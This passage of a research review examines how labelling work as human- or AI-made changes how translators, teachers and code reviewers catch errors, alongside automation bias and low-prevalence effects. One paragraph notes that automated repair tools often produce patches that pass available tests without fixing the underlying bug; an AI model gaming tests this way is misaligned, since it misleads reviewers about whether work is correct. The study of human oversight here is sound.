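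AI labels could even make misinformation seem more credible, according to research covered in The Debrief's *AI-generated content*. Together with Wang and colleagues' result, this gives reason to doubt that AI labels reliably make people suspicious of the right claims.

### Translators misled about the source

Professional translators made more changes when they believed a person had produced the text. In a 2020 experiment, Daems and Macken misled some translators about whether they were correcting human or machine work. According to Li and Daems, the translators changed the machine translation most when they believed it was human work, and this combination also improved quality the most.

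Under Daems and Macken's formula, a translator couldn't earn a good score just by making many changes. Robert and colleagues report that differences that did no real harm had a weight of 0, so replacing good words with equally good ones would not have raised the score.

This result seems to conflict with Nahar and colleagues' findings. Participants who believed the author was human corrected more in Daems and Macken's experiment and criticized less in Nahar and colleagues'. But Daems and Macken also gave their two groups different tasks. Translators learn that a good post-editor fixes essential errors and leaves matters of taste alone, so those who believe they are post-editing may make fewer changes even if they don't trust the machine more. The design can't separate the effect of this training from the effect of belief about the author.

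Li and Daems report that quality scores were higher in the two groups with a false belief about the source than in the two groups with a true one, so belief in a human author doesn't explain the whole pattern. One possible reason is that errors stand out more when they aren't the kind the reviewer expects from that author. A reviser who expects a colleague's typing mistakes, for instance, might more readily notice an oddly literal phrase. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

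*Do translator trainees trust machine translation?* (Scansani, Bernardini and colleagues, 2019) found that belief about the author had much less effect among students. The researchers gave 47 master's students in Italy the same English machine translation of two university course descriptions. They told 24 that a person had translated it and 23 that a machine had. Beforehand, they had looked for mistakes that might reveal it was machine-made, then made a few edits so that half of the 60 sentences were correct and half needed changes.

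The table shows the estimated amount of editing, measured roughly as the number of edits per 100 words.

| | Told a person translated it | Told a machine translated it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences that needed changes | 25.4 | 23.6 |
| Correct sentences | 7.3 | 9.0 |

Students who believed a human had translated the text edited the faulty sentences slightly more and the correct ones slightly less. We would expect this pattern if they were better at telling faulty sentences from correct ones, and it points in the same direction as Daems and Macken's result. However, the differences could easily be chance. The label had no significant effect on the overall amount of editing (p = 0.6) or on how fast the students worked, and its effect on editing didn't differ significantly between correct and faulty sentences (p = 0.14).

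Individual sentences showed a more striking but less reliable difference. In a phrase about chemical reactions, the word "reaction" should have been plural and one term didn't match the glossary. Of the students who believed a human had translated the text, 58% (14 of 24) corrected both errors, compared with 35% (8 of 23) of those who believed a machine had. A rough test gives a p-value of about 0.11. Scansani and colleagues also picked this sentence because the two groups edited it so differently, which makes it more likely that the gap arose by chance.

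The students had little reason to show algorithm aversion, because they had taken classes in machine translation and all rated it useful or very useful to translators. The people who edited abstracts for Hazra and colleagues didn't show this aversion either, since they edited the AI abstracts slightly less when they knew the source.

### A wrong mark from a colleague or an algorithm

In one experiment, teachers were more likely to leave an error uncorrected when told that an algorithm had given the mark, but only if the error made the mark too low. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's answers to an exercise and a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or an algorithm. The teacher then decided what mark the work deserved.

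The mark of 5 was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers had a list of which answers were right. The table shows the average distance between their marks and the fair mark. Leaving the 5 unchanged would give a distance of 3.

| | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an algorithm |
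| --- | --- | --- |
| Harsh mark | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient mark | 1.93 | 1.81 |

For harsh marks, the paper reports that the remaining error was 22% larger when teachers were told the mark came from an algorithm rather than a colleague. This gap, about 0.30 points, comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, county and experience. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. The error was large under both labels. Even with a list of the correct answers, teachers who saw a harsh mark labelled as a colleague's gave marks that were 1.38 points away from the fair one on average.

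For lenient marks, Goulas and colleagues detected no difference between the labels, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 points less remaining error under the algorithm label to 0.41 points more. A separate analysis of all the data found that the label mattered significantly more for harsh marks than for lenient ones.

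The teachers checked a number, not machine-written text, so the experiment tests how people respond to a machine's judgement. The list of right and wrong answers made the error visible, so their task was mainly to decide whether to overrule someone else's mark. Since every mark was wrong, the study has no false alarm rate and can't show whether the teachers became less sensitive to errors or just more reluctant to make changes.

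In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains the difference between harsh and lenient marks: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The paper offers some support for this. Teachers' ratings of the marker's ability statistically account for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks, and their ratings of its responsibility account for about 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap.

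However, the evidence for this explanation is weak. Teachers rated the marker after choosing their own mark, so those who had left the 5 unchanged may have rated the marker highly to justify their decision. Teachers also considered the human marker more able than the algorithm in both versions, although the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the algorithm label made harsh marks more persuasive by making the marker seem more able.

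On a scale from −5 to 5, the teachers' willingness to let an AI mark work averaged −1.03. People can apparently express distrust of a machine and still correct it less than they would a colleague. The effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities subjects or felt confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain.

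In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), the same researchers registered a follow-up to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad. Because some of the advice is good, the study could also show how often teachers overrule a correct mark.

Experts in other fields sometimes trust a machine too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions, and that the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists might also have given too little weight to the same predictions from a colleague, so this isn't necessarily algorithm aversion.

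### What could reconcile these results

Differences in task probably explain some of the disagreement. Nahar and colleagues' participants judged an author's reasoning, the teachers decided whether to overrule a verdict, and the translators had to produce a text fit for publication. A human label might lead readers to give an argument the benefit of the doubt but lead translators to expect that the job requires thorough revision. None of these experiments varied the task while keeping the labels and errors the same, so this explanation is untested.

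Li and Daems's comparison of news and literary translation comes closest, but it relied on students' guesses about the source. Li and Daems suggest, without testing either idea, that students may be less tolerant of human translations of news and machine translations of literature, and that students put more effort into a text when they have clearer expectations of the result.

How competent the machine seems could also matter. People might defer to an algorithm when a task seems to follow fixed rules, such as adding up marks, and distrust it when the task seems to need taste or experience. The teachers' comments partly fit this. One teacher wrote that AI was fair and accurate in science subjects but not good at grading in the humanities. Yet the algorithm label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among humanities teachers, the opposite of what that comment suggests.

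Goulas and colleagues measured perceived competence but didn't vary it. They propose that future experiments do so, for example by giving people different information about a system's past accuracy. If perceived competence is the explanation, reviewers who see a good record should leave more of the system's errors uncorrected. Wang and colleagues did vary what people knew about AI, and explaining the technology weakened the AI label's effect on perceived accuracy. But they explained what the technology does rather than how well it works, so their experiment tested familiarity more than competence.

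Politeness towards human authors fits Nahar and colleagues' results better than it fits the others. The translators made more changes to work they thought was a colleague's than to work they thought was a machine's, and the teachers overruled a harsh mark more readily when they thought it came from a colleague. A general reluctance to criticise people would predict the opposite. For the teachers, though, kindness to the student may have outweighed politeness towards the colleague, since raising a harsh mark helps the student.

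None of these experiments tested politeness directly. Researchers could do so by having people review the same text, labeled as human-written, and telling half of them that the author will see their comments and the other half that only the researchers will. If the second group reported many more errors, the first group had probably noticed some of them and kept quiet. If both groups missed the same errors, politeness would be an unlikely explanation, and the label would more plausibly have affected how carefully people read.

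## Reviewers of code labelled as human or machine work

In code review, one developer proposes a change to a program, called a patch, and another reads it, comments on it and decides whether to accept it. On sites such as GitHub, the patch usually arrives as a pull request, a page that shows the changed lines and a short message from the author.

Code review suits experiments on authorship labels because bugs are easier to define than errors in prose. Researchers can plant a bug and show that the program now does the wrong thing, whereas two translators may disagree about whether a phrase needs correcting. Researchers can also attribute a patch to any author, human or machine, and use an eye tracker to record which lines a reviewer looks at and for how long.

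The experiments measure four things that are easy to confuse. Attention is where and how long reviewers look, ratings are their opinions of the code or its author, rejection is their decision to turn a patch down, and detection is whether they find the bugs. A reviewer can study a faulty line for a minute and still approve it, or reject a correct patch. The number of comments is also a weak measure of detection. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which only about 15% of the changes resulting from code review affected what the program did, while the rest improved things like structure and documentation.

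### Patches from automatic repair tools

Before language models wrote much code, the machine author in these experiments was an automated program repair tool, software that generates bug fixes without a programmer. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) recruited 37 computer science students to review 60 real pull requests while lying in a brain scanner. Each patch changed about three lines. Students saw the supposed author for five seconds (a photo of a man, a photo of a woman or a picture of a computer) and then had 25 seconds to accept or reject the patch. The researchers made two versions of the materials and changed each patch's supposed author between them, to separate the effect of the label from the quality of the patch.

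| Supposed author | Patches accepted | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman | 84.4% | 20.8 seconds |
| Man | 79.7% | 21.7 seconds |
| Machine | 78.0% | 21.7 seconds |

Huang and colleagues conclude that students were less likely to accept a patch labelled as a machine's. The effect was small but statistically significant, with students accepting 78% of these patches, about 4 points below the average for the two human labels. Most of that difference comes from the patches with a woman's photo. The gap between the machine and the man is less than 2 points, and a rough test gives a p-value of about 0.5. Students also spent the same time on both. Afterwards they acknowledged a bias against machines but no gender bias, although their decisions differed more between the man and the woman than between the man and the machine.

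These rejection rates combine good and bad patches, so students who rejected a few more machine-labelled patches may have caught more bad ones or rejected more good ones.

In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) tracked the eyes of ten students reviewing six patches to a large charting program. Each student saw three patches attributed to a repair tool and three to an invented programmer, regardless of who or what had written them. They had up to ten minutes per patch and could look through the rest of the program, including its tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether part of the program works.

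Students spent more of their effort on the patched code when the patch carried the programmer's name, and more on the tests when it carried the tool's name. The paper reports that the overall shift in attention was significant, with an F statistic of 2.149 on 1 and 5 degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.05. But that F statistic would give a p-value of about 0.2, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. The finding would be tentative even without this discrepancy, because the study had ten students.

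It is reasonable for reviewers to look at the tests when a patch comes from a repair tool, because such tools often produce patches that pass the available tests without fixing the underlying problem. Looking for cases the tests leave out may help them catch a bad patch, but reviewers who are reassured by a passing test may be fooled, as the programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment often were.

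Bertram and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels in accuracy, time or acceptance. But ten students each reviewed six patches, giving only 60 decisions, 30 under each label. Only a difference in accuracy of roughly 25 percentage points would have been significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement. Students rated the human-labelled patches as more readable and better styled, but they rated the machine-labelled ones higher for overall quality and said they would rather trust a critical task to the tool.

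### Longer looks at AI-labelled code

Khojah and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with practitioners and with a language model as the supposed author. Their 32 participants came from 20 organisations and had an average of seven years' experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code before ChatGPT and GitHub's coding assistant Copilot came out. In two of the four files, a highlighted comment attributed one stretch of code to an internal chatbot called CodeForgeAI. Other participants saw the same stretch with no label.

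The eye tracker measured total fixation time, which is the sum of all the times the eyes rested on a piece of code for more than a fifth of a second, and the length of the jumps between fixations. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of close, line-by-line reading and long ones as a sign of skimming.

The AI label lengthened fixation time, mostly on complicated code. Participants spent about 5 seconds (a third) longer on one six-line passage and about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a 25-line passage. The label made almost no difference on short, simple code. It also didn't change the length of the jumps between fixations, with an estimated effect of 0.01 and a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.10. Many participants said they had reviewed the AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but by this measure they had only looked at it for longer.

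The length of eye movements is weak evidence that reviewers were "no more thorough". A reviewer who reads a function twice in the same careful way will double the fixation time without changing the length of the jumps, and most people would call that more thorough. The measure can show that participants didn't change their style of reading, but not that the extra seconds were wasted.

It is also unclear whether reviewers looked at the labelled code for longer because they believed an AI had written it. The label included the prompt that the chatbot had supposedly received, and 14 of the 32 participants said they had used this prompt. Some treated it as a specification and checked the code against it, looking back and forth between the two. The unlabelled code came with no such description. Presenting the same sentence above the code as a colleague's note would show how much of the extra time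 came from having something to compare the code with.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files, such as a wrong variable or a wrong function call, but told participants beforehand that they would not be scored on finding them. The experiment therefore has no hit rate. They cite a study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, which is some reason to think longer looks help. But this was a correlation, and better reviewers may simply recognise suspicious code and linger on it. People can also look straight at an error without noticing it, as did the readers who fixated both copies of a doubled "the" and still missed the repetition.

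The interviews suggest how a label could affect detection without changing how carefully people read. Twenty participants said they applied the same criteria to all the code, and twelve said they looked for different things when the code had an AI label. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and looked for poor style or inconsistency with the rest of the program, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. If people do search this way, an AI label could lead them to catch more bugs of one kind and fewer of another, and the overall detection rate might hardly change.

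One game developer's comment is close to the hypothesis about unfamiliar writing. The developer would assume that a person who wrote strangely complex code had a reason for doing so, but would immediately find the same code strange if it came from an AI. On this account, reviewers can see the oddity equally well under both labels, but explain it away only when a person wrote the code. Giving people this benefit of the doubt would make reviewers miss real bugs in human code, but without it they would also question unusual code that is correct.

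In *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 28 developers check and fix Copilot-written code, and told only half of them where it came from. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the developers were unreliable at recognising machine code without help, so the label probably gave the informed group information the others lacked. Informed developers searched more and moved their eyes more often between the code and its comments. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, summarise the result as an increase in some forms of checking effort and in performance. This is the best sign so far that an AI label can help people deal with faulty code, though the sample is small and workload also rose. The developers were also repairing the code themselves, which may help people understand it better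 than reading someone else's patch does.

### Ratings of the code and of its author

An AI label can lower reviewers' opinion of a programmer without changing their opinion of the code. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same Python snippet, which another engineer had supposedly written either with or without AI help. Reviewers rated the author's competence 9% lower when they believed the author had used AI.

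*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that engineers' ratings of the coder's competence fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale. Their ratings of the code went from 7.02 to 6.90, a difference that could easily be chance. The engineers apparently didn't see more wrong with the code, but they thought less of someone who had needed help to write it, especially a woman (a drop of 0.83 points, against 0.41 for a man).

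Only engineers who hadn't adopted AI tools imposed this penalty. They rated competence 0.90 points lower, while those who used AI made no significant distinction. The researchers couldn't randomly assign engineers to use AI, so this difference may have arisen because engineers who already thought poorly of AI-assisted work were less willing to try it, rather than because using AI removes the prejudice.

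Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, looked for the same penalty at Microsoft in late 2025. Of their participants, 97.8% used AI to generate code at least occasionally. Each of 447 engineers reviewed four snippets. A message with each snippet stated whether its author had used AI, and the page gave the author's rank, either Level 1 (junior) or Principal (senior). The researchers assigned both labels at random.

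The AI label had no detectable effect on any rating. Its estimated effect on a composite measure of the author's competence was −0.03 standardised units (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). Butler and colleagues report that this interval excludes a penalty as large as the one Acar and colleagues found. The author's rank did affect ratings. When the same code was attributed to a senior author, engineers rated the author 0.18 units higher for competence and the code 0.15 units higher for effectiveness. They considered code attributed to a junior author less readable and less secure.

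The effect of rank shows that these ratings could reveal a bias, which makes the missing AI effect more informative. But the rank effect doesn't show that people read the AI label, and Butler and colleagues didn't ask each participant whether they had noticed it. At least some had, since engineers mentioned AI in their written feedback in 28 of 238 reviews with the AI label and in 7 of 236 without it. If many others hadn't, the true effect of knowing about the AI could be larger than the estimate.

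The label's wording also limits the result, because it described a person who had used AI and who remained responsible for the code. Engineers might react differently to a patch that an AI agent wrote and submitted by itself. The repair tools in the 2020 experiments worked that way, so the older and newer results differ in what the label claimed as well as in date.

Neither label changed the number of comments that engineers left. That number is the study's closest measure of error detection, but a comment can be about a variable's name rather than a bug. Some participants left no comments even on snippets with bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one. This requirement raises the number of comments but not necessarily the number of bugs reported.

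Three of the four snippets contained planted bugs, eight in all. The 447 engineers therefore had 3,576 opportunities to catch one, far more than in the other experiments described here. If the researchers still have the text of the inline comments, someone could check which comments identify a planted bug and compare the hit rates under the two labels. Comments on the fourth snippet, which had no planted bugs, and on the correct lines of the other three would give an idea of how often reviewers raised false alarms.

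### What reviewers say about rejecting AI code

Developers say they are much harder on AI code than these ratings suggest. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking each the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. Of these, 64.9% said they began with less trust in the AI pull requests, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. If some uncertainty remained at the end of a review, 19.4% said they would block a person's pull request and 43.9% said they would block an AI's.

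*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a similar survey about code that has already passed its automated checks. For all eight types of change, reviewers were less willing to accept the AI version than the human one without further explanation. The drop was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), where 146 respondents rated the AI version lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher.

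The surveys and the experiments may differ partly because the surveys ask people to compare. A respondent who answers the same question first about a human and then about an AI can see what the researchers are interested in, and may exaggerate the contrast. Self-reports in this field have also been unreliable. Khojah and colleagues' participants overstated how differently they read, and Huang and colleagues' students reported a different bias from the one they showed.

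The surveys also cover responsibility for the code, which the experiments left out. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29.3% said they would pause a review of an AI pull request because nobody had clearly taken responsibility for it, about twice the share who would do so for a human pull request. In the Microsoft experiment, every snippet had a responsible human author. Reviewers might therefore be sincere in both settings, because they could distrust code that has no owner and still care little whether an owner used AI.

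If reviewers do block more AI code, they are applying a stricter standard to it, which will stop more good patches as well as more bad ones. Asking for an explanation may be more useful, because the answer can contain information that the code doesn't. A reviewer who learns why an author removed a check can judge whether the reason is sound. Neither survey tested whether such explanations help people tell good code from bad.

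### Accepting wrong revisions and rejecting right ones

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring how well reviewers catch errors in code under the two labels. It studied revisions, which are small changes that someone proposes in response to a reviewer's comment and another developer can accept or reject with one click. Each of 385 participants reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision. The revision was labelled as human or AI work and was either correct or incorrect. The surrounding code was either simple or complex.

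Because the researchers knew which revisions were wrong, they could distinguish accepting an incorrect revision, which they call over-compliance, from rejecting a correct one, which they call under-compliance. If rejecting counts as flagging, the rate of over-compliance is the miss rate and the rate of under-compliance is the false alarm rate. The experiments on attention and ratings lack both measures.

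The label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions, but code complexity did. Participants accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The researchers found no statistical support that this effect differed between the two labels.

People may have missed more errors in complex code because they were less able to tell correct revisions from incorrect ones (lower sensitivity) or because they were more willing to accept any revision (a more lenient criterion). If they were more lenient, they should also have rejected fewer of the correct revisions. Singh and colleagues had expected people under a heavier mental load to rely on the ready-made suggestion, which would look more like leniency.

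Singh and colleagues' result makes the longer looks in Khojah and colleagues' experiment less encouraging. Khojah and colleagues' participants gave AI-labelled code the most extra time when it was complicated, and Singh and colleagues' participants also accepted more wrong revisions in complicated code. If the extra time helped people catch errors, an AI label should have reduced wrong acceptances most in complicated code, but Singh and colleagues found no clear sign of that. The comparison is loose because they didn't track eye movements and used a different task.

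The lack of statistical support does not rule out a real effect. If about half the people under each label judged an incorrect revision, the comparison of miss rates includes roughly 96 people per label. With a miss rate near 50%, the margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus 14 percentage points. An AI label that helped reviewers stop 5 more incorrect revisions in every 100 would be useful, but an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect that improvement. It would more easily detect an effect as large as the one Nahar and colleagues found for fallacies, where a human label removed more than half the gap between ratings of sound and flawed comments.

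Rejecting a wrong revision is also easier than finding a bug in an ordinary patch, because a revision is short and comes with a comment that points to the relevant lines. In a long pull request, reviewers have to decide for themselves where to spend their time, and the eye-tracking experiments suggest that a label influences this decision. An AI label on one function might help reviewers find a bug there but make them miss one in the unlabelled function below it.

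## How checking changes as machine text becomes routine

Most of the experiments on machine text lasted a single session, and some ran when generative AI was still new to many participants. Someone who reads machine text every day may check it quite differently after a year, so any advantage that depends on unfamiliarity could disappear.

Over that year the reader learns how the machine writes, comes to trust it if it is usually right, and encounters fewer errors per page if the system is good. These changes tend to happen together but should affect checking differently. Learning the style could raise or lower sensitivity. Trust can lower sensitivity because readers pay less attention, and it can also make them less willing to object. Rarer errors mostly affect the criterion, and they should have the same effect on someone checking a very careful human author's work.

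### Learning to recognise machine prose

People who use language models a lot can become very good at recognising machine prose. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine people to read non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or a model had written each one. Each human article was paired with a machine article that had the same title and subtitle. On the first 60 articles, half of them written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, how well the readers did depended almost entirely on their experience with language models.

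| | Four people who rarely or never wrote with language models | Five people who often did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine articles recognised | 57% | 93% |
| Human articles wrongly called machine-written | 52% | 3% |
| d′ for authorship (rough estimate) | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The five frequent users judged 300 articles in all, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro. Their majority vote was wrong about one, an o1-pro article. Nobody had trained them or told them which of their answers were right.

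Individually, the five were less reliable. One recognised only 5 of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles, and none of the 30 that the researchers had generated with instructions designed to evade detection. Another had never used Claude and relied heavily on words that models overuse, such as "crucial". In the batch with Claude's articles, this person wrongly called 30% of the human articles machine-written. The researchers found four of the five by looking for people with a similar background to an early top performer, so the experiment can't show how common this skill is or whether using language models produces it.

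The frequent users looked for words typical of machine text, formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings, all of which can appear in an accurate article. There seems to be no study of whether people who recognise machine style are also better at finding factual errors in machine text.

Readers who learn to recognise machine style may not become better at catching errors. The signs of that style run through the whole article, so they don't show which sentence is wrong. A reader who recognises them learns roughly what an AI label would have told them, and labels have had small or inconsistent effects on how well people catch errors. Recognition could also make readers who think well of the machine trust the text more.

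Experience could still help reviewers catch some kinds of error. Someone who has found several invented references in a model's output may start to look up every reference, though that habit comes from learning what errors the model makes rather than from learning its writing style. The noisy-channel theory also predicts that experience helps with typing errors, because a reader who learns that a writer rarely drops words should be less likely to fill in a missing one without noticing. But readers have few chances to use this advantage when a model rarely drops words, and it does not help them catch a believable wrong date.

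Researchers could test this by giving the same machine text, with known errors, to frequent and infrequent users of language models. They would also need a human-written text with matched errors, because the frequent users might be better editors in general.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish errors of omission from errors of commission. A writer who relies on a spell-checker makes an error of omission by overlooking a misspelling the software didn't underline, and an error of commission by accepting a wrong correction. When a machine drafts the whole text, approving a false statement resembles an error of commission, and failing to notice that a necessary warning is missing resembles an error of omission, since nothing on the page prompts the reviewer to think of it.

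*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a closely related idea, automation complacency, as a general expectation that the technology will work, held without knowing whether it will. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which complacent people attend less to the parts of their work that a machine handles. If so, complacent reviewers would miss errors they could easily see if they looked.

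For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One checked the system's work at first but then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became more careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The interviews can't show how long such renewed care lasts.

The same researchers then had 36 people do programming tasks with an AI coding agent, which sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed a check, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed. They often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Growing trust need not explain these misses, because people had no failed check to alert them to the defect.

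Checking less can also be a sensible response to a better system. Suppose it takes three minutes to check a claim properly. A reviewer then finds an error about every 15 minutes if 20% of the claims are wrong, but only about every five hours if 1% are. Several of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked important work more carefully than unimportant work. Reviewers with limited time ought to do this, but checking less becomes a problem when they stop checking the important work too.

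In experiments by Acar, Butler, Goulas and their colleagues, engineers who use AI and teachers who feel confident with technology seemed less suspicious of AI. But none of the experiments followed the same people as they became used to AI, so they can't show whether experience made the difference.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies that link sustained AI use to weaker skills, less critical thinking and reduced vigilance. A complacent editor will miss more errors in machine text, but one who no longer knows the subject well will miss more in human text too.

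### Attitudes to AI and missed errors

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's existing views of AI, or their first impressions of a particular system, predict how many errors they miss. The researchers showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves so they could control which were wrong. They counted only the last seven of the ten tables, and four of those seven came with a wrong value.

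About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation at least a week earlier, in a seemingly unrelated survey. The more sceptical people caught more of the wrong values than those with more favourable attitudes. They also wrongly rejected more correct values, but they were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

The sceptics' greater accuracy is partly due to the experiment's design, because more than half of the values were wrong. Rejecting all seven would have been right 57% of the time, and accepting all seven only 43%. If a sceptic caught 10 percentage points more of the errors than an enthusiast but wrongly rejected 5 points more of the correct values, the sceptic's accuracy would be about 3.6 points higher in this experiment. With a system that gets only 5% of values wrong, it would be about 4.3 points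 lower. Catching more errors might still justify the extra false rejections, depending on how much harm a missed error does, but the experiment doesn't show that scepticism improves accuracy in general.

It also can't show that favourable attitudes cause people to miss errors, since the researchers measured attitudes but didn't change them. They did change people's first impressions, by making the first three values all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to the next seven. Three tables may be far too few to build or destroy trust, so the result is weak evidence about what happens after months of mostly good output.

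Requiring people to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one led them to reject fewer values. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher (68%, against 66%). This looks like a change in their criterion for rejecting a value. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no meaningful effect.

The kind of error made a much bigger difference. Participants caught 82% of the values with a mistake such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught just 31% of the errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. One correct value was hard to verify for similar reasons, and 79% of participants rejected it. Every participant believed the values came from an AI, so the experiment can't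 show whether they would have treated a human assistant's values differently.

### Less effort when the machine seems sure

People put less effort into checking a claim when an AI's assessment of it seems confident. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they earned more for accurate answers. Next to each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% were true.

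Participants spent roughly 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. In a second experiment, the same kind of estimate reduced effort even on average. With the estimate, people consulted outside sources for 63% of statements and spent 44.6 seconds on each, compared with 69% and 48.3 seconds without it.

Participants also overruled the AI too often, so this is not simple over-reliance. Whenever its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to overconfidence in what participants knew or had found out themselves, rather than to distrust of the AI. Participants could therefore work less because of the AI and still give its estimate too little weight. Their accuracy was higher with the estimates (72.3%) than without them (68.9%), so the added information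 more than made up for the lost effort.

Readers of ordinary machine-generated text usually have no such estimate. In these experiments, a 50% estimate was a warning to look more carefully, but a language model can state a guess and a well-known fact in the same confident tone. Readers who check less carefully because the text sounds confident will also check its false statements less carefully. The AI in the experiments judged other people's statements, and the experiments measured people's immediate response to its confidence, not a habit developed through use.

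### When errors become rare

Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors as errors become rare, even if their trust hasn't changed. The evidence comes mostly from visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when a target was present in half of the searches, and 30% when one was present in only 1% of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists have since found this "low-prevalence effect" in radiologists and airport security officers.

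When targets are rare, people seem to report them less readily (a higher criterion), but their ability to tell targets from everything else (sensitivity) changes little. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, which is a very large shift. Sensitivity differed by 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, so the true shift may be somewhat smaller.

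To see how such a shift could affect a proofreader, suppose a text has 1,000 sentences, 10 of them wrong, and the proofreader's d′ stays at 2.

| | Criterion of 0 | Criterion of 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 84% | 58% |
| False alarm rate | 16% | 3.6% |
| Errors caught, out of 10 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| Needless flags | 157 | 36 |

The higher criterion loses between two and three errors and saves about 120 needless flags.

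Other evidence suggests that attention lapses too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, asking reviewers to flag more readily won't help much, because reviewers whose minds have wandered don't notice the errors.

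The rarity of each kind of target may matter, not just the rarity of targets overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, someone who has seen a few invented references in machine text might stay alert for them but overlook a missing "not".

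### Does rarity hide errors in text?

The effect could be weaker for checking prose than for searching images. A baggage screener knows what a gun looks like, but an error in a report can take almost any form. Screeners in the laboratory are also often told after every image whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in criterion with this feedback. Editors seldom get feedback so quickly.

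Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the low-prevalence effect with a 2018 finding by Levari and others, who had people sort items that differed by degrees, such as dots ranging from purple to blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call more of the purplish ones blue. An editor who receives ever cleaner drafts might likewise start to object to phrases that once seemed acceptable. The crowd workers who kept marking errors in published news, mostly where there were none, may have been doing something similar. This is more likely to affect matters of degree, such as awkward wording, than a date, which is either right or wrong.

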